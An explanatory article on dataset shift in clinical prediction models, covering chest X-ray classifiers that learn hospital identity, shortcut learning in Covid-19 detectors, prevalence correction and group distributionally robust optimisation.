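# Dataset shift, spurious correlations and group distributionally robust optimisation in clinical prediction

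## Dataset shift and why low average error can mislead

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of having a disease or of a later outcome from recorded data such as age, blood results or an X-ray. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* gives two examples. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of death after cardiac surgery, and surgical services use it to benchmark their quality. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of ischaemic heart disease or stroke, and doctors use it to decide on prevention.

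Such models often do worse at a new hospital, or at the same hospital some years later. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) recount that Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and that it failed on data from elsewhere. Two decades later, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic engine built from one site's data could work at others, because surveys had found that the frequency and presentation of disease varied so much from place to place.

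A model can fail in use because of dataset shift, which is any difference between the distribution of its training data and that of the data it is used on. Some of these failures come from spurious features, which are inputs that predict the disease in the training data without being signs of it, such as a mark on an X-ray that reveals which hospital took it. Core features reflect the disease itself and keep their meaning across hospitals. One proposed remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to do well on the group of patients for which it performs worst, instead of on average.

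### How a model is trained and tested

Training needs a loss, a number for how bad a single prediction was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient turns out to have pneumonia, a predicted risk of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a predicted risk of 0.1 costs 2.30. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ training cases, where $x_i$ stands for a patient's recorded features and $y_i$ for the label, ill or well:

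$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Every case has the same weight in this sum. Nothing in it refers to hospitals, scanners or kinds of patient.

Accuracy, the share of cases that the model labels correctly, is the simplest measure of performance. It doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the model makes, so clinicians also look at sensitivity (the share of ill patients whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it doesn't flag). All three depend on the cut-off above which a predicted risk counts as positive. The AUC, or area under the curve, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

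The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk does not change it. For this reason, *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) treats calibration separately. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a set of patients an average risk of 0.4, 40% of them should have the condition. A doctor who weighs the predicted risk against the risk of a treatment needs calibration as well as a good AUC.

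Where the test cases come from also matters. An internal test uses held-out cases from the training hospitals, while an external test uses cases from other hospitals. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) call external validation studies important but often neglected. Internal tests can overstate a model's performance even at the training hospitals. Lasko and colleagues recall that the developers of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, at first split their data by image and not by patient, so the same person could appear in both training and test sets. After they fixed the leak, the model still failed to generalise to other sites.

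### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as a change in the joint distribution of features $X$ and label $Y$, so that $P_{\text{old}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(X,Y)$. The joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. The mix of patients differs between hospitals, but patients with the same record have the same risk at either one. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) takes its cases from eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. One of its target hospitals has younger patients and more African American patients, while another has older patients. A model that had learned $P(Y\mid X)$ perfectly would still predict the correct risks at a new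 hospital, but real models only approximate it, and they do so best where the training data were dense. For example, a straight line that fits the risk of fifty-year-olds well can be far off at eighty-five.

Under label shift, also called prevalence shift or prior probability shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, a disease may be more common in one hospital than in another but look the same when it occurs. Pure label shift is less common than textbooks suggest. Wan and colleagues describe a model for deep vein thrombosis that was developed in secondary care and then tried in primary care, where fewer patients have the condition. Its sensitivity and specificity both fell. Both depend on $P(X\mid Y)$, so a change in prevalence alone could not have lowered them. The patients with the condition, those without it, or both must also have looked different.

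Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so that the same record carries a different risk. According to *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), it can arise when cancer centres have different standards of care, so that patients with identical recorded features fare better at one centre than at another. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe another case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems because of spurious alerts. Covid-19 had changed the hospital's patient population, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

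*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept shift" only when $P(X)$ stays constant, whereas Wan and colleagues drop that condition because several things usually change at once. The Michigan case fits only the looser definition, since the patients changed as well. Butler and colleagues say that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare.

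They also use a fictional hospital example to show that identifying the type of shift is not enough to choose the right remedy. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there. The investigators try importance weighting, the usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new hospital's patients, but it barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the monitors against each other.

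### Shift can hurt a model that uses no spurious feature

It would be convenient if a model that relied only on real signs of disease were safe to move. It is not, and a little arithmetic is enough to see why. Take a test for pneumonia with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and suppose that both figures hold everywhere. A clinician with a positive result in hand wants its positive predictive value, the probability that this patient is ill, which *Diagnostic tests performance indices* describes as the inverse probability of sensitivity. By Bayes' theorem, with prevalence $\pi$,

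$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

Pneumonia had a prevalence of 34.2% in one of the chest X-ray collections that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and 1.2% in another. For 10,000 patients at each prevalence the test gives these results:

| | Prevalence 34.2% | Prevalence 1.2% |
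|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 3,420 | 120 |
| True positives (90% of them) | 3,078 | 108 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 6,580 | 9,880 |
| False positives (10% of them) | 658 | 988 |
| All positive results | 3,736 | 1,096 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 10% |

The test distinguishes ill from healthy people equally well in both places, but a positive result is correct about four times in five where prevalence is higher and one time in ten where it is lower. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change with prevalence, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*.

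Predicted probabilities go wrong in the same way, but they can be corrected by adjusting the prior with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* describes. The odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, at the higher prevalence and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, at the lower. When a model is moved from the higher prevalence to the lower, all its predicted odds should therefore be divided by about 43. If the unadjusted model predicts a 50% risk, the patient's actual risk is 2.3%. For a logistic model, the correction only changes the intercept. However, Wan and colleagues point out that a hospital seldom has an accurate figure for the prevalence among the patients on whom the model will be used.

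The AUC does not reflect any of this, because it compares random ill patients with random healthy ones and so does not change under pure label shift. Something similar happened to models that predicted death after surgery at a single hospital during the first wave of Covid-19. About 1% of patients died in hospital. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that the AUC of the models built with XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, hardly changed, while the trade-off between precision (another name for positive predictive value) and sensitivity worsened drastically. The number of patients was small, but we would expect this pattern from the arithmetic when the outcome is rare.

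Prevalence is the easiest of these problems to fix. Lasko and colleagues note that many conditions include several subtypes, some easier to predict than others, so the same model performs worse at a hospital with more of the harder subtypes. Conversely, a test set full of easy negatives makes a model look better than it is. Definitions of a condition can also differ between datasets. Epic's sepsis model performed worse when outside researchers evaluated it, and Lasko and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a more careful definition of sepsis in the new data.

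Datasets can also differ because of causes that nobody recorded. Wan and colleagues describe work on sleep apnoea in which researchers selected people from the general population to match a sleep clinic's patients on every measured characteristic. Prediction still did not perform equally well in the two groups, because some of the reasons people go to a sleep clinic are never recorded. Removing spurious features would not have solved any of these problems.

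### What an average hides

A training set is rarely one homogeneous population. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write it as a mixture of groups:

$$P = \sum_{g} \alpha_g P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of cases within group $g$, and $\alpha_g$ is that group's share of the data. The shares add up to one. A group is a subset of cases defined by an attribute (a recorded property such as hospital, scanner, sex or age band), or by an attribute and the label together, such as women with pneumonia. Subpopulation shift is dataset shift in which each $P_g$ stays the same and only the shares change, from $\alpha_g$ to $\beta_g$.

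The average loss splits in the same way into $\sum_g \alpha_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$. A group with a tiny share can therefore have a very high loss and barely raise the average. Suppose that a group makes up 2% of the data, and that a model is right for 40% of the patients in it and 95% of all other patients. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40%, or 93.9%, which looks fine. In a clinic where that group makes up half of the patients, the same model is right 67.5% of the time.

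ERM can cause such a gap. With these shares, a change to the model that lowers the majority's average loss by 0.01 reduces the overall average loss even if it raises the small group's loss by as much as 0.48. A very flexible model may be able to fit both groups well, but when improving the fit for one group worsens it for the other, ERM favours the majority.

One of Yang and colleagues' datasets combines chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford, and 98.3% of its patients do not have pneumonia. Standard training reached an average accuracy of 98.3% and an AUC of 0.93, but its worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where it is lowest) was zero. A model that predicted no pneumonia for every patient would get the same two accuracies. A summary table in the same paper lists the worst-group accuracy as 50.1%, so the size of the failure is uncertain, but even 50.1% is far below the average accuracy.

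If the next hospital could have any mix of patient groups, the average loss there would be highest if every patient came from the group with the highest loss. Group DRO minimises this worst-case loss.

### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Groups can fail for different reasons. To separate them, Yang and colleagues suppose that each input $x$ consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$. Bayes' theorem and the chain rule of probability then give

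$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The core-feature term measures how strongly the real signs of disease indicate the label $y$. The attribute term measures, among cases with the same core features, how much more common the attribute is in those with label $y$ than in all of them. The class term $P(y)$ is the prevalence. Yang and colleagues assume that the core-feature term stays the same between training and use, so harmful shift comes from changes in the other two terms. The split is an idealisation because nobody can list the core features of an X-ray separately.

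The formula is easier to use as odds. Dividing the expression for "ill" by the expression for "healthy" cancels the denominators and leaves three ratios to multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid \text{ill})}{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid \text{healthy})} \cdot \frac{P(a\mid \text{ill}, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid \text{healthy}, x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{healthy})}$$

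A spurious correlation is one between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. The Boston and Stanford data contain one by design, since 90% of the pneumonia cases come from Boston and 90% of the healthy cases from Stanford. If the site is otherwise unrelated to the core features, the attribute ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a Boston image and 1/9 for a Stanford one. The site then carries as much weight as the result of the pneumonia test above, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. An X-ray whose core features are equally likely with or without pneumonia gets a pneumonia risk of 13.5% if it comes from Boston and 0.2% if it comes from Stanford. These probabilities are correct for the training data but wrong where both sites have the same prevalence, because the ratio there should be 1.

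Attribute imbalance means that some attributes are much rarer than others in the training data but not where the model is used. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the largest group by race, sex and label holds 22.6% of the training images and the smallest 2.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the harm to the formula's attribute term, which they expect to lower the model's confidence for under-represented patients. That argument seems incomplete. If Black women are equally rare among the ill and the healthy, their attribute ratio is 1, as it is for everyone else, and the formula predicts no harm. The model can still learn poorly because it has few examples of these patients and its errors on them have little effect on the average.

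Class imbalance works through the class term. When one label is far more common than the other in training, the model favours it. In a dataset of clinical notes that Yang and colleagues use to predict death in hospital, about nine in ten patients survive, so predicting survival without reading the notes is usually correct. If the model is then used on a ward where more patients die, this is label shift. The imbalance can matter even without such a change if missing a death is worse than a false alarm.

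The last kind, which Yang and colleagues call attribute generalisation, involves attributes that never occur in training, such as a new hospital or a scanner model bought after the data were collected. The share $\alpha_g$ of such a group is zero, so the training data cannot be used to estimate its attribute term. Giving more weight to groups on which the model does badly cannot help either, because this group has no training cases to weight. The model must have learned the core features well enough to predict without familiar attributes. Yang and colleagues consider this harder than coping with the other shifts, and they consider this kind of shift more common in real data. None of the four clinical datasets in their benchmark contains it, and in all four the test cases come from the same hospitals as the training cases.

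## How chest X-ray models learn to recognise the hospital

A chest X-ray model receives only the image, but the image contains many clues about which hospital it came from. Hospitals use different scanners, settings and file formats, which leave traces in the pixels. They also treat different patients, so a disease can be many times more common at one hospital than at another. When a training set pools images from such hospitals, the traces predict the disease, and a model can lower its average loss by using them, just as it can by using shadows on the lung.

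### What the hospital alone is worth

Zech and colleagues published counts detailed enough to quantify this. Their 158,323 frontal radiographs came from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and the Indiana University network.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 12,904 | 30,805 | 3,683 |
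| Mean age | 63.2 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Radiographs with pneumonia | 14,515 (34.2%) | 1,353 (1.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients. Labelling widened the gap between sites, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive when the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites.

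The odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH, which is the correction factor from the previous section for a model that moves between them. When the training set includes both hospitals, knowing which one an image came from changes the patient's odds of pneumonia by the same factor. A Mount Sinai patient whose lung findings are equally likely with or without pneumonia has a 34.2% risk, while an NIH patient whose findings are nine times as likely with pneumonia as without has a risk of only 9.9%. The NIH patient ranks lower despite having more suspicious lungs, and that ranking is correct for the pooled data.

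Standard training leads to these predictions because they lower the loss. Suppose that a model ignores the lungs and gives the same probability $p$ to every image from a hospital with prevalence $\pi$. Its average loss there is

$$-\pi \ln p - (1-\pi)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = \pi$. If the model cannot tell Mount Sinai from NIH, its best single probability is the pooled prevalence of 10.3%, and its average loss is 0.331. If it can, it predicts 34.2% for one hospital and 1.2% for the other, and the loss falls to 0.224. Recognising the hospital therefore removes about a third of the loss before the model has learned anything about pneumonia.

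A real model also uses the lungs, but the same thing happens. As Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, put it, unconstrained training calibrates each group to its own prevalence in the training data. Their remedy is to bring every group to a common prevalence $\pi^*$, with the same adjustment of the odds as in the previous section. A risk $r$ from a group with prevalence $\pi_g$ becomes $r^*$, where

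$$\frac{r^*}{1-r^*} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

With a common prevalence of 10%, the risk for the Mount Sinai image above falls from 34.2% to 10% and the risk for the NIH image rises from 9.9% to 50%, so their order reverses. The formula reorders only images from different hospitals, because within one hospital it moves every risk in the same direction and preserves the ranking.

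The AUC rewards hospital recognition too. Imagine a "model" that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and does nothing else. Of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, and of the 138,648 without it, 79.9% came from NIH. Drawing one image at random from each set gives these possibilities:

| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Ranking |
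|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Correct |
| Same hospital | Same hospital | 25.2% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.731 + 0.252/2, or 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran the same ranking on their test images alone and got 0.861, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.855 to 0.866. That AUC would be acceptable for many published diagnostic models, yet the ranking uses no information about the lungs. Within either hospital all images tie, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

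### How an image gives its hospital away

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

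A model trained at a single hospital can still learn to recognise where a scan was taken. One network correctly identified whether portable scans at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The researchers later discovered that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the archive stored with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of the scanner predicted it.

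Later experiments stripped away more of the image. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used four public collections: NIH's, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They took 100,000 images from each, converted them to one file format and size, and trained networks to name the source. The best network reached the following F1 scores (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and guessing would give about 25%):

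| What the network received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6% |
| Cropped image cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8% |
| Cropped image with all pixels shuffled | 62.5% |

Shuffling every pixel destroys all shapes and textures and leaves only the distribution of brightness, yet the network still identified the source far more often than chance. Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture provide most of the information that identifies the source. The lung outlines are harder to interpret, because the lungs fill more of the image in PadChest than in the other datasets. That could reflect how the hospital positions and crops its images, or who its patients are.

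In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cropped each image in the same four collections to the central 8 by 8 pixels. From these crops, a network identified the correct collection 73% of the time and separated the Boston and Stanford images from the NIH and Spanish ones with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers also examined networks they had trained only to detect disease. A simple linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from these networks' internal features, even for hospitals that had supplied no training images, but it could predict the disease from the same features only 70–80% of the time.

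Large pretrained models retain information about the scanner and institution that produced an image. According to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier using these models' features identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution from 37 options with 46.6% accuracy.

Sometimes the trace is in the image file's properties rather than the picture. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) gave a decision-tree model only the file properties, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, from a popular collection of children's chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. The model reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.992 in cross-validation on the training images, but 0.496, no better than chance, on the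 collection's official test images. Researchers who pool the collection and split it again at random, as some have done, risk keeping this shortcut in both the training and test sets.

A model that can identify the hospital does not necessarily use this information to predict disease. Showing that it does requires comparing the model's performance on data where the hospital is correlated with disease to its performance on data where the two are uncorrelated.

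### The pneumonia models at a third hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on Mount Sinai images, on NIH images and on both together. They kept each patient's images in either the training or the test set, and reserved Indiana for external testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows:

| Training data | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
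|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model's AUC of 0.931 is far above its AUC at either hospital alone (0.805 and 0.733). As calculated earlier, both X-rays come from the same hospital in about a quarter of all pairs. To reach 0.931 overall, the model must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. Sorting by hospital alone does almost as well on those pairs, so the high AUC is not evidence that the model was good at finding pneumonia.

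The pooled model's AUC was 0.815 at Indiana, significantly lower than its 0.931 on the combined test set from its two training hospitals. This was still at least as high as its AUC at either training hospital alone, and higher than either single-hospital model's AUC at Indiana. Telling hospitals apart could raise the model's AUC on the combined test set but not on a test set from one hospital, so most of the drop is the loss of this unwarranted advantage.

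Performance did not fall significantly in two of the study's five comparisons. The NIH model scored 0.750 on NIH images and 0.725 on Indiana images, and the Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai images and 0.756 on Indiana images. These results are weak evidence that the models transferred well, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model at Indiana ran from 0.674 to 0.838, which is consistent with either a serious decline or none. The comparisons between the two large hospitals, NIH and Mount Sinai, were more precise, and each model did significantly worse at the other hospital.

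So far the hospitals differed in patients, machines and labels as well as in prevalence. To isolate prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. Overall prevalence was always 5%, and men and women had equal prevalence, but the split between the hospitals varied. The table adds the AUC that one can calculate for sorting by hospital alone:

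| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Model, both hospitals | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose with the difference in prevalence, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is the study's best evidence that the models used hospital identity, since little else changed between cohorts. The Indiana column suggests that they also learned less about pneumonia as a result, but this evidence is weaker. The intervals for the lowest Indiana AUC (0.641) and the balanced cohort's (0.732) overlap from 0.645 to 0.730. The published significance tests compare each model's internal AUC with its external AUC, but do not compare the five models at Indiana.

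A model's AUC can also stay high while its predictions become unusable. Its calibration slope is 1 when its predicted risks spread out as much as they should. Across the study's comparisons, the slope ranged from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai model at NIH, to 10.4, for the NIH model at Mount Sinai. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH images had an average AUC of 0.857 across eight findings there and 0.824 on Stanford's CheXpert images. On a different set of findings in VinDr-CXR, whose labels were cleaner, its AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. But with the cut-off tuned at NIH, its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, even though its AUC for oedema stayed above 0.82.

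### When each source supplies only one diagnosis

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers training models to detect the disease had few X-rays of infected patients. Many took these from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding, because every systematic difference between the sources coincides with the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai and NIH, some patients at each hospital were exceptions to the rule that Mount Sinai means pneumonia. Covid-19 training sets built from two sources in this way contain no such exceptions, so a method such as group DRO has no counterexamples to give more weight.

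DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector from two datasets:

- Dataset I combined 408 Covid-19 images, gathered from figures in scientific papers and other websites, with 112,120 uninfected images from NIH.
- Dataset II looked safer, because all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. Its 1,596 Covid-19 images came from several hospitals there, and its 96,270 other images from one hospital in earlier years.

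DeGrave and colleagues trained a model on each of two datasets and tested both models on both datasets. Both models had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from their training dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. Choosing sources from one region had not helped the models generalise.

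The researchers checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on fixed image features, also showed a gap. It remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. They made this check because the infected patients in the Spanish data were labelled by a laboratory test, and so might have had less visible disease.

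The researchers then looked for the features that the models used, with saliency maps (which highlight influential pixels) and with networks that redraw an uninfected image to resemble an infected one. The lungs mattered, and the redrawing networks changed their opacity, as a radiologist would expect. But the maps also highlighted left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To test whether the markers affected predictions, the researchers swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's image. The uninfected patient's predicted risk rose from about one in a million to just under 50%. The infected patient's predicted odds fell by a factor of almost 300, though the predicted risk was still very high. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders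 to the top corners of the image, where infected patients' shoulders tended to be, also raised the predicted risk.

Even the external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate how well these models detect Covid-19. Positioning differed between infected and uninfected patients in a similar way in both datasets, so a model that learned this shortcut from one could also use it on the other. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

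At least one published detector failed in a similar way. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) tested two detectors on X-ray collections from Stanford and Boston that predate the disease. COVID-Net, which had training data of the kind that DeGrave and colleagues criticise, flagged 55.3% of the Stanford images and 23.4% of the Boston ones as Covid-19, while CoroNet flagged only 1.3% and 0.06%. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.82 internally and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. A model with an internal AUC of 0.99 looks better but can do worse at another hospital. At one fixed cut-off, though, the 2022 detector found only about half of the infected patients in every dataset.

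The shortcut may be something a person would not notice. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its settings, can be shortcuts in Covid-19 data.

The problem extends beyond Covid-19 and chest X-rays. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, wanted to improve a model for a Canadian breast screening programme, which had only 149 suspicious examinations among 5,997. They added abnormal cases from two outside collections but used only Canadian normal cases. On the same Canadian test set, the AUC fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. They had processed all images identically, but a classifier could still tell the collections apart almost perfectly.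 The model had probably learned to treat foreign origin as a sign of abnormality, which does not help it find abnormal mammograms among Canadian ones.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that each institution should supply both positive and negative cases. This prevents the worst case, in which the hospital completely determines the label, but prevalence can still differ between hospitals.

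### When adding a second hospital hurts

Compton and colleagues measured how often such ordinary differences harm models. They used their four collections and nine labels: seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding". Pneumonia, for example, was labelled in 6.8% of the Boston images and 1.3% of NIH's. Each combination of a label and an ordered pair of hospitals was one setting, which made 108 in all. In each setting, they trained one model on images from the first hospital and another on images from both. They then tested both models on held-out images from both hospitals and recorded the accuracy in four groups, the patients with and without the label at each hospital.

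Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of settings (47 of 108), even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. Part of the benefit of adding the data came from having a larger training set. When the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the first hospital's dataset, adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings.

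To test whether hospital recognition caused the declines, Compton and colleagues considered the rule that patients at the higher-prevalence hospital are ill and patients at the other are healthy. A model that relies on this rule should improve on patients the rule classifies correctly and get worse on the rest. They found that pattern in 37 of the 47 settings with a decline. They also point out that the worst group was usually one for which the rule fails, but this is weaker evidence because it was also true in most settings without a decline.

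Some of the damage may have a simpler cause than hospital recognition. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16, so the typical model was wrong about most patients in some group. If that group consists of ill patients, adding a hospital with little pneumonia can reduce accuracy further, because it lowers predicted risks everywhere and more ill patients fall below the cut-off. Consistent with this, Compton and colleagues found that, for most diseases, results were worse when the added hospital's prevalence was lower relative to the first hospital's. However, lower predicted risks everywhere would also improve accuracy for healthy patients at both hospitals, which does not fit well with the pattern in the 37 settings.

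Adding training data from another hospital nearly always helped models detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but seldom helped them detect pneumonia, although the prevalence of both conditions differed greatly between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see than pneumonia, so a model gains less from recognising the hospital.

An obvious remedy is to balance the data so that the disease is equally common at both hospitals. The CXRMultisite benchmark, the combination of Boston and Stanford images described in the previous section, does the reverse and creates a strong imbalance on purpose. Compton and colleagues balanced each pair by discarding cases, usually healthy ones, from the hospital with the lower prevalence. The results depended on whether adding the hospital had done harm:

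| | Adding the hospital had hurt (47 settings) | Adding the hospital had helped (61 settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing improved on the unbalanced pair | 45 | 35 |
| Balancing made it worse | 2 | 26 |

Balancing therefore nearly always helped where performance had suffered, and it helped most where the two prevalences differed most. But the balanced pair beat the first hospital alone in only 33 of the 45 improved settings. In the other 12, using the first hospital alone was at least as good.

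Where adding the hospital had already helped, the drawback of balancing was probably the loss of training cases. Across all 108 settings, training on balanced pairs of hospitals gave worse results than training on a single hospital 27% of the time, and 16% when the researchers held the size of the training set constant.

Lost data cannot explain that remaining 16%. Compton and colleagues point to a theoretical result that balancing makes hospital and disease independent in the dataset as a whole, but not necessarily among images that look alike. If an image leaves some doubt about its hospital, hospital and disease can still be related given that image, and a model can learn from the relation. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and those models' features identified the hospital with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other labels. This fits the theory,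 although it is only one disease.

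## Treatment traces, demographics and care routines as spurious features

Besides disease and the hospital, a model can detect past treatment, demographics and care routines in its inputs. An X-ray can show that a doctor has already treated the patient, and a network can infer the patient's race from the image. A health record lists the tests doctors ordered and the hour they ordered them. All of these features can predict the label in the training data, but their correlation with it depends on doctors' decisions or the make-up of the patient population, which vary between hospitals.

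### Chest drains and hidden stratification

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Doctors insert the drain after diagnosing the pneumothorax, so it predicts the label in any collection that includes images of treated patients, but it doesn't help identify the condition in patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

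In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test images for drains. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

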